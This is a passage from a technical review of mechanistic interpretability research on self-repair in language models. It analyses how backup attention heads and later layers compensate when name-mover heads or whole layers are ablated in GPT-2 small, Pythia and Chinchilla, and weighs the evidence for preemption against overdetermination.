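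Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because a component can easily add 1 to it but has no simple way to add 20 points of probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the baseline. The log-probability of the correct token also levels off once that token is the model's top guess. However, the logit difference can improve just because the wrong answer's logit fell. Damage that pushes the model towards uniform guessing can therefore look like recovery if the model previously favoured the wrong answer.

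The choice of metric affects real measurements too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patching the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, on a factual recall task. Probability gave the last token of the subject's name much more weight than logit difference did. The paper's ratio for this weight was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference when the experimenters replaced tokens in the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 when they added noise.

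When a decision depends on a threshold, ablating and patching the same component can give different results. According to a theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), patching one component can flip a decision even when no single ablation does. The margin has redundant protection against losing a component, while a patch can push beyond the value it copies from the other prompt. The paper reports both results for the same site in one trained network, where ablation alone would have made the component look dispensable.

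Continuous measures help, but Mueller points out that researchers usually then apply a cutoff, keeping only components whose effect is large enough, which brings the threshold back. With a cutoff of 1, the circuit would include neither component in the partial case, because removing either one alone lowers the margin by only 0.5, even though together they supply the whole margin of 2.5.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

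Measuring a head's contribution in the intact model works for a backup head that is already known. Finding unknown backups is harder, and Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail altogether. Their Proposition 1 covers three measurements of a component: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing the component alone. They construct a model in which a backup b and an irrelevant component n match on all three, but only b matters once the primary is removed.

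The construction is short. Let q be 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is not, and let both b and n have an activation of 1. The logits are:

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) · a_b] · w

Here a_b is the activation of b, w is a direction that favours the answer, and n does not appear. When the primary is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever a_b is, so removing b has no effect and the derivative is zero, as for n. Without the primary, the bracket equals a_b, and b supplies the entire contribution.

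Gong and colleagues call b a dormant backup, but its activation is 1 in both runs. The rest of the network uses that activation only when the primary is removed. For on/off values, the bracket equals "q or a_b", the same function as the capped sum in the overdetermination case. If an experimenter removes the primary and freezes b at its intact activation, the answer survives, so by the freezing test the two components overdetermine the answer. But if the analyst counts the product (1 − q) · a_b as the backup's contribution, that contribution was 0 in the intact run, and the primary preempted it. The classification depends on whether the analyst's variable is b's activation or the part of it that reaches the output.

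The proposition shows only that such a model exists. In a transformer, a head at the last position adds its output to the residual stream, which gives it a direct path to the logits. It would be a coincidence if the rest of the network cancelled this direct effect exactly, so a real backup head is unlikely to be so well hidden. On GPT-2 small, scores computed from the intact run alone identified the known backups somewhat better than chance, but much less well than a comparison of two runs.

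Gong and colleagues propose measuring the effect of removing each candidate twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and ranking the candidates by how much the effect grows. By their Proposition 2, this change in effect is the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one primary head, including interactions that tests of pairs would miss. For example, suppose a backup responds only when two primary heads are both missing. Removing either one alone leaves it inactive, so every pairwise interaction between the backup and a primary head is zero, and the whole effect is in the three-way term. Removing the full primary set captures this effect without anyone having to list the combinations. For GPT-2 small, with 141 heads left after removing the three name movers, the method takes 284 passes over the prompts.

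Proposition 2 is an algebraic identity that holds for any network, so it adds no doubtful assumptions, but it also can't classify the cases. In both early preemption and overdetermination, the effect of removing the backup grows from 0 to 2. The actual ranking score uses the squared size of the effect, weighted across the vocabulary. Applied to the margin alone, the score would be 4 in both of these cases, 3.75 for partial overdetermination and −1.96 for erasure. It would therefore separate backups from erasers, but not idle backups from active, redundant ones.

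### Does an ablated run show what would have happened?

Early preemption requires that the backup would have produced the answer without the primary, and the evidence for that comes from ablated runs. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation may put the network into a combination of internal states that no prompt could produce. The model was not trained to handle such states. They suggest that some self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of pushing the model outside its normal range.

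An ablated run shows what logits the model would have produced if the head's output had been the replacement vector, because a transformer's logits are a fixed function of its activations. Experimenters can run this alternative, whereas philosophers who discuss Suzy and Billy have to judge what would have happened. The dispute is about whether the result shows anything about how the model works on ordinary text.

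*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an intervention that changes a network's output by a route natural inputs don't use. The network has three hidden units, and a positive total means class A. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit and never the third. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class-B input switches the network to class A, but for one of the two class-B inputs the switch happens entirely through the third unit. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state back into the range of natural class-A states, the switch disappeared.

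A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. An idle backup head fits this definition. The claim that it is really a backup would be stronger if the same head did the same job on some prompts without any intervention. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text, which makes it less likely that these heads' response to ablation is only an artefact.

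Resample ablation reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a value the head produces on another prompt may still form a new combination with the other activations in the run. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is natural. They caution that keeping altered states closer to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

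Freezing arguably goes further from natural states than plain removal does. In the erasure case, the frozen eraser still writes −1.4 when there is nothing left to cancel, so the margin falls to −1.4 and the wrong name comes first. The drop of 2 correctly measures what the primary wrote, but the negative margin does not mean the model would have preferred the wrong name without the primary. When the eraser is free to respond, the margin is 0.

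The objection therefore weakens some claims much more than others. It does not apply to a backup's intact contribution, which is measured in an ordinary run. Recruited contributions are more vulnerable to it, and they are more convincing if they hold up under replacements from many different prompts. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If the claim is only that the model keeps working with a head disabled, the ablated run tests it directly, however unnatural it is.

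## How much of a removed contribution is restored

To find how much of a removed component's contribution is restored, researchers compare the loss at the output with the component's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues made this comparison for every layer of a model much larger than GPT-2 small. The loss at the output is not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit margin fell by only 5%, but if the name movers had supplied only 5% of the margin, there would have been nothing to repair.

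### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

The experiments used Chinchilla 7B, which has 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements built to test methods of editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The experimenters removed the attention output or the MLP output of one layer at a time, replacing it with outputs from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first.

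On individual prompts, later layers responded to a removal in two ways. When attention layer 18 was removed, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers lowered that token's logit less than they had in the intact run.

To measure the response over the whole dataset, McGrath and colleagues defined a compensatory effect. When the removed component is the attention output of layer k, it is:

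CE = [sum of ΔDE(a_l) for l = k+1 to L] + [sum of ΔDE(m_l) for l = k to L]

Here a_l and m_l are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, L is the last layer, and ΔDE is a component's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. The MLP sum starts at layer k because a layer's MLP runs after its attention heads. For example, if the removed layer added 2 to the logit, and the direct effect of a later attention layer goes from 0.5 to 1.5 and that of a later MLP layer from −0.8 to −0.4, the compensatory effect is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, or 70% of the loss. Unlike the self-repair formula of Rushing and Nanda, which starts from the change in the logit, this one adds up the responses of later components and has no separate term for the final normalisation.

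For each layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the removed layer's direct effect across prompts. The share of variance explained measures how closely the compensatory effect follows the direct effect, and the slope measures how large it is relative to the direct effect. If the compensatory effect were always exactly a tenth of the direct effect, the line would explain 100% of the variance with a slope of only 0.1.

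The two quantities correlated well only at intermediate depths. Early layers write almost nothing directly to the logit, and the last layers have few components after them that could respond. The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so removing a layer still did some damage on average. That fits the paper's estimate that about 70% of the contribution is restored in the middle layers.

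The kind of response changed with depth. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers accounted for considerably more of the response than later MLP layers did. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that opposed the top token less. The closest fit in the study therefore comes from a layer where hardly any backup took over, and the evidence there points to erasure, which is neither preemption nor overdetermination. Nearer the middle of the network, the restored 70% combines erasure with increased contributions from attention layers.

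### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns to work without them. If so, an ablation would resemble damage that occurred many times in training.

Chinchilla 7B showed self-repair even though it was trained without any form of dropout. This shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, though McGrath and colleagues go further and consider the dropout hypothesis disproved. Dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small. Testing that would take two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

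Self-repair is harder to explain in models trained without dropout, because they would be using parameters to protect against a loss that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness much as dropout does. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct errors left by earlier layers, so that a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. They call this speculative and note that some kinds of head don't seem to be backed up at all.

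These explanations bear differently on the causal question, but none settles it. Random losses in training would favor a pair of heads that both always write the answer as much as a pair in which one writes it only when the other fails. The draft-answer account predicts the second kind of pair, and so early preemption.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one head at a time and used text from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens and also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B.

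Most heads matter only occasionally, so an average over all tokens would mostly cover cases where the head was doing nothing relevant. The measurements therefore used, for each head, only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model family showed partial self-repair. When such a head was removed, the correct token's logit fell, but by less than the head had contributed. Some repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No other head or MLP layer follows them, so this repair could only come from the final normalisation.

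The amount of repair varied so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda reject any rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". It varied as much between tokens for a single head. They plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two of them, head 11 in layer 22 and head 6 in layer 20, looked repaired on average, but individual tokens scattered widely around that average. The other two showed no clear relation between the head's direct effect and how much the logit changed when the head was removed. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the original direct effect. They had hoped that removing single heads would give cleaner results than removing whole layers, but the results were still noisy.

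Some of this scatter may come from the method. McGrath and colleagues saw large differences between replacements on the same prompt, so they averaged over 15 of them. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the strength of a standard ablation differs from prompt to prompt, because it depends on how far apart the component's values are on two prompts with opposite answers. If that gap is small, an ordinary replacement value can amount to an extreme intervention. They found much more regular responses when they set the strength themselves, but these results are averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so they don't show how much of the scatter between single tokens would disappear.

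The choice of score could matter too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that measuring an ablation's effect by the drop in the target token's raw logit or by the drop in the logit margin gives opposite directions in up to 45% of cases in GPT-2. In both GPT-2 and OLMo-2 1B, removing more components sometimes appeared to do less damage when measured by the raw logit. Both self-repair studies subtract the average logit first, but that does not show whether a particular competing token gained as much as the correct one.

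Even with a good score, token-level results are difficult to turn into a percentage. Suppose a head contributes 2 on one token, where the network restores nothing, and 0.1 on another, where the network restores 0.3. The restored fractions are 0% and 300%, which average 150%. Capping each fraction at 100% lowers the average to 50%, and dividing the total repair by the total contribution gives 0.3/2.1, or 14%. Rushing and Nanda describe uncapped fractions as uninterpretable because tokens with tiny direct effects dominate the average. They therefore capped the fractions in the one percentage they report, which concerns the final normalisation.

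### Equal damage in models of different sizes

The two early studies removed each component's whole contribution, whatever its size, which makes it hard to compare models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, instead removed about the same amount from each model. They used 2,000 prompts of the Mary and John type and six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they zeroed the heads that copy the correct name, starting with the strongest, until these heads' combined direct effect on the margin had fallen by about 0.8. They then calculated exactly how much of the repair came from each source.

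| Pythia model | Removed contribution | Fall in margin | Share restored | From suppressing heads | From other heads | From MLP layers | From normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
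| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A negative fall means a rise. The last four columns add up to the restored amount, apart from rounding. The suppressing heads lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict, and their column shows how much less they did so after the ablation.

The three smaller models restored everything or slightly more, and the three larger ones restored less than half. The 32% for Pythia 6.9B is compatible with the 70% for Chinchilla 7B, a model of similar size, because the two experiments differ in almost every other respect. The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers by resampling on factual prompts and measured the top token's logit, while the Pythia experiment zeroed selected heads on a copying task and measured the margin between two names. The share also depends on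 the amount of damage. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the 410M model more by removing its ten strongest copying heads, it restored about 80% instead of 108%. The restored percentage therefore depends on the experiment and is not a fixed property of a model.

Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. In the 410M model, rounding the weights of ten copying heads to 4-bit precision with a deliberately crude method left the heads working but reduced their contribution to the margin by 1.70. The margin fell by only 0.54, so the network made up for 68% of the loss.

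The rows for the 410M and 1.4B models show that similar total repair can have different causes. Both models restored slightly more than they had lost. In the 410M model, about two thirds of the repair came from suppressing heads that had worked against the answer in the intact run. In the 1.4B model, 96% came from other heads increasing their contributions.

The column for other heads does not establish preemption either, because it shows how much their contributions increased, not what they were contributing before the removal. It also includes copying heads that the experimenters left in place. Those heads already attend to the correct name in the intact run, so some of the increase may come from them rather than from heads that had been idle.

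### One output at a time

A claim about actual causation concerns one output on one occasion, but most of these figures are averages over many prompts. An average share of one half can come from a mixture of prompts where the backup is active and prompts where it is idle, and averaging the results of the freezing test does not reveal this. Suppose a primary head adds 2 to the margin on every prompt, and its only backup supplies 2 whenever the primary is missing. With the primary intact, the backup contributes 1 on average, which could mean 1 on every prompt in one network and, in another, 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest.

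| | Uniform network, every prompt | Mixed network, backup active | Mixed network, backup idle | Mixed network, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact margin | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Margin without the primary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Margin without the primary, backup frozen | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two networks have the same averages in every row, including the freezing test. With a threshold of 0, every answer of the uniform network is partially overdetermined. In the mixed network, half the answers are fully overdetermined, and in the other half the primary preempted its backup. When the backup is frozen, the two names tie on half of the mixed network's prompts, although the average margin of 1 in the last row suggests that the answer survives.

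An average doesn't show whether an effect was partial on every prompt or complete on only some. Gong and colleagues report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small added 0.57 to the margin in the intact run and 1.68 after the removal of the name movers. The backups may have been about one third active on every prompt, or fully active on a third of the prompts and idle on the others. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge a similar problem with their capped percentage for the final normalisation, which averages around 30%. They say this could partly mean that the effect exceeded the head's whole contribution on 30% of tokens.

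Some evidence suggests that a model can use different circuits for different prompts on the same task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified the most important connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts that test subject-verb agreement. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. They also differed by template on the Mary and John task. The study did not examine self-repair, so it doesn't show that backup heads are active on some templates and idle on others. But it does make an average over mixed templates a poor guide to any one template.

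The Chinchilla results point the other way for one layer, layer 23. If the network fully repaired a random 70% of prompts and left the rest unrepaired, the slope would be 0.7, but the fitted line could explain at most 70% of the variance because the all-or-nothing response would scatter the points. At layer 23 the line explained 92%, so if the slope there was near 0.7, the response must have been graded and fairly consistent across prompts. But almost all of that response came from MLP layers making smaller opposing contributions, so the close fit is evidence about erasure and provides little evidence about backup heads. For single heads, the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found is compatible with a mixture of fully repaired and unrepaired prompts.

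Measuring total repair on a single prompt would avoid the problem of averaging, but the analyst would still need each later component's own term in the intact run on that prompt. Gupta and colleagues computed all their quantities prompt by prompt before averaging, so this breakdown would require no new kind of experiment.

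## Backup attention heads

Researchers have measured what the backups for GPT-2 small's name-moving heads wrote in the intact run, but mostly as totals for groups of heads, averaged over prompts.

### What the name movers do

An attention head at the last position of the prompt computes a query vector from the residual stream there and a key vector from the stream at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets. The head copies information from the earlier positions in proportion to their attention and adds the result to the stream at the last position.

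To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a prompt with three random names. They froze every other head, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through the MLP layers. Replacing the output of any of three heads greatly reduced the margin: L9H6 (layer 9, head 6), L9H9 and L10H0. On average, these heads give 59% of their attention to "Mary". They also copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head's output favoured most in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head.

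Four heads in layers 7 and 8 cause the name movers to attend to "Mary" and not "John". At the last position, they write into the residual stream that John is the repeated name, and this information enters the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues reversed it, the average margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred John. The information stays in the stream after the name movers have used it, so a head in layer 10 or 11 can use it too.

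### How the backups came to light

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to check that they had not missed any copies, and the margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that write the answer, using the damaged network. Heads that had raised the margin slightly before the removal were now the main contributors. From these they kept eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

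The paper describes the eight in two ways. The main text says that they do not normally move the name to the output and take on the role only when the name movers are gone, which is early preemption. The appendix, which mentions the slight positive effects, points towards partial overdetermination. The eight also behaved quite differently from one another in the intact run:

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact run | Margin before and after removing it |
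|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Attends to Mary and copies the name | 2.11 → 1.88 |
| L10H6 | Attends to Mary and copies the name | 1.88 → 1.65 |
| L10H2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 1.65 → 1.49 |
| L10H1 | Attends to Mary and copies the name | 1.49 → 1.37 |
| L11H2 | Attends more to John and copies that name | 1.37 → 0.95 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second John and seems to copy it | 0.95 → 0.81 |
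| L9H0 | Attends to Mary and copies the name | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| L11H9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.45 → 0.41 |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Wang and colleagues set every head outside their 26-head circuit to its average output. They removed the three name movers, then the first six backups one at a time in the order shown. For the last two rows, they first removed a different set of heads. Each drop therefore depends on which heads were already missing, and none of them is a recruited contribution.

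In the intact run, L11H2 favoured the wrong name, yet removing it from the damaged circuit reduced performance more than removing any other backup head. It is in the last layer, so only an MLP layer and the final normalisation come after it. If the full network behaves like the isolated circuit, L11H2 worked against the correct answer in the intact run but supported it after the ablation, which is neither preemption nor overdetermination.

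The order of the layers also limits which of the eight heads can respond to the ablation. L9H0 and L9H7 cannot, since no name mover is in an earlier layer. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of L9H6 and L9H9 but not L10H0, and only the two in layer 11 can respond to all three. Any new output from the eight must therefore come from the six in layers 10 and 11. L9H0 was already copying Mary before the ablation, so it was an active contributor rather than a reserve.

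### Contributions before and after the removal

Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads wrote towards the correct name, first with the three name movers intact and then with their outputs set to zero. They used 96 prompts of one form and repeated the measurement on four random samples. In the table, the row for MLP layers and embeddings is the margin left after subtracting the contributions of all 144 heads.

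| Direct effect on the margin | Intact run | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| MLP layers and embeddings | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers contributed 2.52 to the margin, but ablating them lowered it by only 0.28, so the rest of the network made up about 89% of the loss. The backups account for only half of that recovery. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, which together lowered the margin in the intact run and raised it after the ablation. These include the two negative name movers, which reduce the logit of the name that the model is about to predict.

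The backup heads contributed 0.57 in the intact run and a further 1.11 without the name movers, so they were already supplying about a third (0.57/1.68) of their total without the name movers. Gong and colleagues call these heads dormant but acknowledge that real backups keep some signal in the intact run. Here that signal was 22% of the intact margin, which is more than a trace.

The contribution of one backup, L10H6, rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near 0.01. The average over all eight backups also rose from 0.07 to 0.21, so L10H6 is typical of the group, but these figures don't show how much the heads differ. The heads must differ somewhat, since two of them cannot change their output. If L11H2 and L9H7 did favour John in the intact run, the total of 0.57 includes negative terms, and the other six heads together contributed more than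 0.57.

Other measurements also suggest that the backups were active before the ablation. From the last position, they gave "Mary" 19% of their attention on average, against 3% for other heads. Removing the name movers lengthened the backups' output vectors by only 15%, but tripled their contribution to the margin. The vectors were therefore already nearly full length before the ablation, but only a small part of them favoured Mary over John. On this evidence, a backup can contribute little to one comparison between two names while most of its output does something else.

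### Removing the backups

Another way to compare the groups is to remove them. Erramilli (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Tomography* with the same three name movers and eight backups. The main difference is that Gong and colleagues replaced each head's output with zero, whereas Erramilli replaced it with the head's average output on prompts with the same template.

| Fall in the margin | Gong and colleagues | Erramilli |
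|---|---|---|
| Remove the name movers | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Remove the backups | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Remove both groups | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Remove the backups when the name movers are already gone | 1.02 | 1.41 |

The last row is the difference between the third and the first. Gong and colleagues report that joint removal does 1.9 times the damage of the separate removals. They get this ratio by dividing 1.30 by 0.67, the sum of the effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time. The ratio is 2.2 if 1.30 is divided by 0.58, the sum of the effects of the two group removals. The same ratio is 2.3 in Erramilli's experiment.

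These ratios are convincing evidence that the two groups overlap, but they fit early preemption and overdetermination equally well. The second row is more useful for telling the two apart. Removing an idle group should cause no drop, but removing the backups from an otherwise intact network caused a drop of 0.30 or 0.35. This is 29% or 25% of the drop from the same removal once the name movers were gone, not far from the one third obtained from the direct effects.

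The two replacement values, zero and a head's average output, are the two possible reference points for measuring its contribution, and the backups contributed in the intact run on both measures. Erramilli also repeated the group removals with four wordings and two orders of the names, using both replacement values. Removing both groups did more damage than the sum of the separate effects, by about 1.08 on average with mean ablation and by 1.27 with zero ablation.

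The interaction between name movers and backups is strongest when both groups are entirely absent. Erramilli measured 239 partial removals, in which some heads from each group were missing, and tried to predict the damage from the number of heads removed per group. Adding an interaction term reduced the average error only from 0.386 to 0.377. Removals that nearly eliminate both groups are rare in such a sample, even though Erramilli included extra cases with at least two name movers missing.

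### Why the rise of 1.11 and the freezing loss of 0.57 differ

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and also froze the eight backups at their intact outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57 ± 0.09. One might have expected a further fall of 1.11, since freezing prevents the rise they had measured.

The 1.11 is a change in direct effect, which counts what the backups write towards the answer and ignores how later components respond. The 0.57 is a total effect, because everything after the frozen heads recomputes its output. Four of the eight backups are in layer 10, so the heads in layer 11 and the last two MLP layers can read what those four write. Suppose the backups add 1.11 towards Mary and a later component responds by removing 0.54, for a net gain of 0.57. Freezing the backups prevents both the gain and the response, so the margin falls by 0.57. A head that suppresses whichever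 name is already ahead would behave like this. The later parts of the network thus partly compensate for the loss of the backups' contribution.

A smaller difference comes from the final normalisation, because Gong and colleagues computed each run's direct effects with that run's own σ. If σ falls after the ablation, a head has a larger direct effect even if its output is unchanged, so some of the 1.11 may not come from new output.

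The freezing loss and the backups' intact contribution both happen to be 0.57, but the first is what the backups added after the name movers were removed and the second is what they were already adding before. Combining the freezing result with the joint removal gives another estimate of how active the backups were before the removal. Without the name movers, the margin is 2.29. Freezing the backups lowers it to about 1.72, and removing them lowers it to 1.27. The backups therefore contribute 1.02 in the ablated run, of which roughly 0.57 is recruited and 0.45, or 44%, comes from the outputs they already had. The estimates of the intact share range from 25% to 44%, so none is close to 0 or 100%.

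Wang and colleagues' list of eight backup heads is also incomplete. Freezing the eight heads whose effect grew most after the name movers were removed caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the eight listed heads did, and the two sets had only four heads in common. In another test, Gong and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little in the intact run. They found three from the list and two others, L11H1 and L11H6.

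### Recruitment by degrees

A backup could switch on fully as soon as anything is missing, or respond in proportion to the loss. To distinguish these possibilities, Gong and colleagues weakened all three name movers together by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and at each step measured how much the margin fell when they also removed one backup.

| Name movers weakened by | Margin | Average fall from removing one backup |
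|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

The last column does not start at zero, and it rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, with no threshold at which the backups turn on. Removing the name movers one at a time gave a similar gradual increase, from 0.046 with all three present to 0.102 with none, while removing randomly chosen heads gave no increase. These are averages, so thresholds that differ between prompts could also produce a straight line, but a single threshold shared by all prompts could not.

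The backups' response is also specific to the heads that were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, change in the output and depth in the network. They then tested whether removing these sets exposed the same backups. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.94 for the name movers and about 0.40 for the matched sets. The name movers' score stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 when head outputs were replaced with zeros, averages, outputs from other prompts or random noise.

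These controls address the worry that ablation merely pushes the network into a strange state. A general disturbance of the same size does not recruit the backups, and their recruitment does not depend on a single unnatural replacement value. Rescaling is not the main explanation either, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

### What could switch a backup off

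If the backups can write "Mary", something must be suppressing them in the intact run. The name movers write at the last position, whereas the backups' keys and the information they copy come from earlier positions. A name mover's output can therefore change a later head's query, and so where that head attends, but not the information at the positions it attends to. Once a name mover has written "Mary" to the stream, the backups in layers 10 and 11 would attend less to the "Mary" token or more to other positions.

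Rushing and Nanda would explain this inactivity with their iterative-inference hypothesis, that each layer corrects errors left by earlier ones. On this account, some early component writes a signal that a name needs to be moved. Several heads can move it, and the earliest one to read the signal does so and probably also writes a signal that the task is done, so later heads don't repeat it. If an experimenter removes the first head, the original signal remains in the residual stream with no completion signal, so the next capable head moves the name.

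As part of their evidence, they tested whether a head reacts to its own output by adding that output to the stream the head reads and running the model again. The direct effect of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. They call such heads self-repressing. The hypothesis requires heads like this, which write less when their work is already in the stream. However, other heads were self-reinforcing, and some were a mixture of both. A head never reads its own output in a normal run, so the test shows only that such a sensitivity exists.

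In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the stream that the name movers read, in place of the one the backups normally read. The backups began to move names. The two kinds of head therefore respond to the same input, and something written to the stream between them normally suppresses the backups. But the swap is equivalent to removing every head and MLP layer in between, so it does not show that the name movers' output is what suppresses them. It also can't distinguish a separate completion signal from the mere presence of "Mary" in the stream. The backups sometimes move names on ordinary text without any intervention, which also fits the suppression account, because heads that were only spares would not be expected to do so.

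Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against their own hypothesis. They report anecdotally that induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to be repaired. They suggest that these tasks may be so basic that the model always dedicates the same heads to them. Other tasks need several heads working in sequence, like the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that mark the repeated name, and a later layer may not be able to take over one step of the sequence.

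The measurements on GPT-2 small also conflict with the strict form of the hypothesis, in which the first capable head does the task and the rest do nothing. L10H0 comes after two name movers in layer 9, yet it is one of the three strongest contributors in the intact run, and the backups in layers 10 and 11 are also active. A looser version, in which each head reduces whatever error is left and the error is never quite zero, fits the measurements better. It would explain the straight line in the weakening experiment and why the backups are active in the intact run. But it predicts partial overdetermination, so the hypothesis no longer supports early preemption.

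### Tests on other heads and other models

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the growth in a head's effect predicts repair when the removed heads are not name movers. They removed four kinds of head from GPT-2 small: name movers, heads that mark the repeated name, induction heads, and heads that detect duplicate tokens. They used three forms of prompt for each kind, giving 12 cases. In each case they froze each remaining head in turn and measured how much further performance fell. They then compared the ranking of heads by this drop with the ranking by growth, computed on separate prompts.

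Growth in a head's effect after a removal is a weak guide to how much repair the head carries. Rankings of heads by these two measures agreed more than chance in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. One likely reason is that the growth score counts changes anywhere in the vocabulary, whereas the repair target concerns one particular behaviour.

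The evidence from other models comes from a different task, continuing random token sequences that repeat once. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads they chose using their score. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

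The result is some evidence that induction heads have backups. However, in three of the eight models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage, and an analyst could find those heads without any conditional test. A gradient-based ranking computed from the intact run also did slightly better on average than the new score. Most importantly for the causal question, extra heads that were active all along would pass this test as easily as idle ones, so the result establishes redundancy in eight more models without showing what the redundant heads were doing in the intact run.

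### The margin and the top token

Partial overdetermination fits the eight backups as a group if the effect to be explained is the size of the margin. They contributed before the name movers were removed and contributed more afterwards, and the correct name still won. Early preemption describes the two thirds of their eventual contribution that was recruited after the removal, and overdetermination describes the third that was already there. Individual heads differ, however. L9H0 and L9H7 could not be recruited, L10H6 matches the group average, and L11H2 may have been working against the answer.

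The choice between the two names depends on where the margin stands relative to zero. The figures from Gong and colleagues give the following averages, the last by subtracting the name movers' direct effect from the intact margin:

| Run | Average margin |
|---|---|
| Intact | 2.57 |
| Name movers removed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, eight backups frozen | 1.72 |
| Name movers and backups removed | 1.27 |
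| Name movers removed, everything else frozen | 0.06 |

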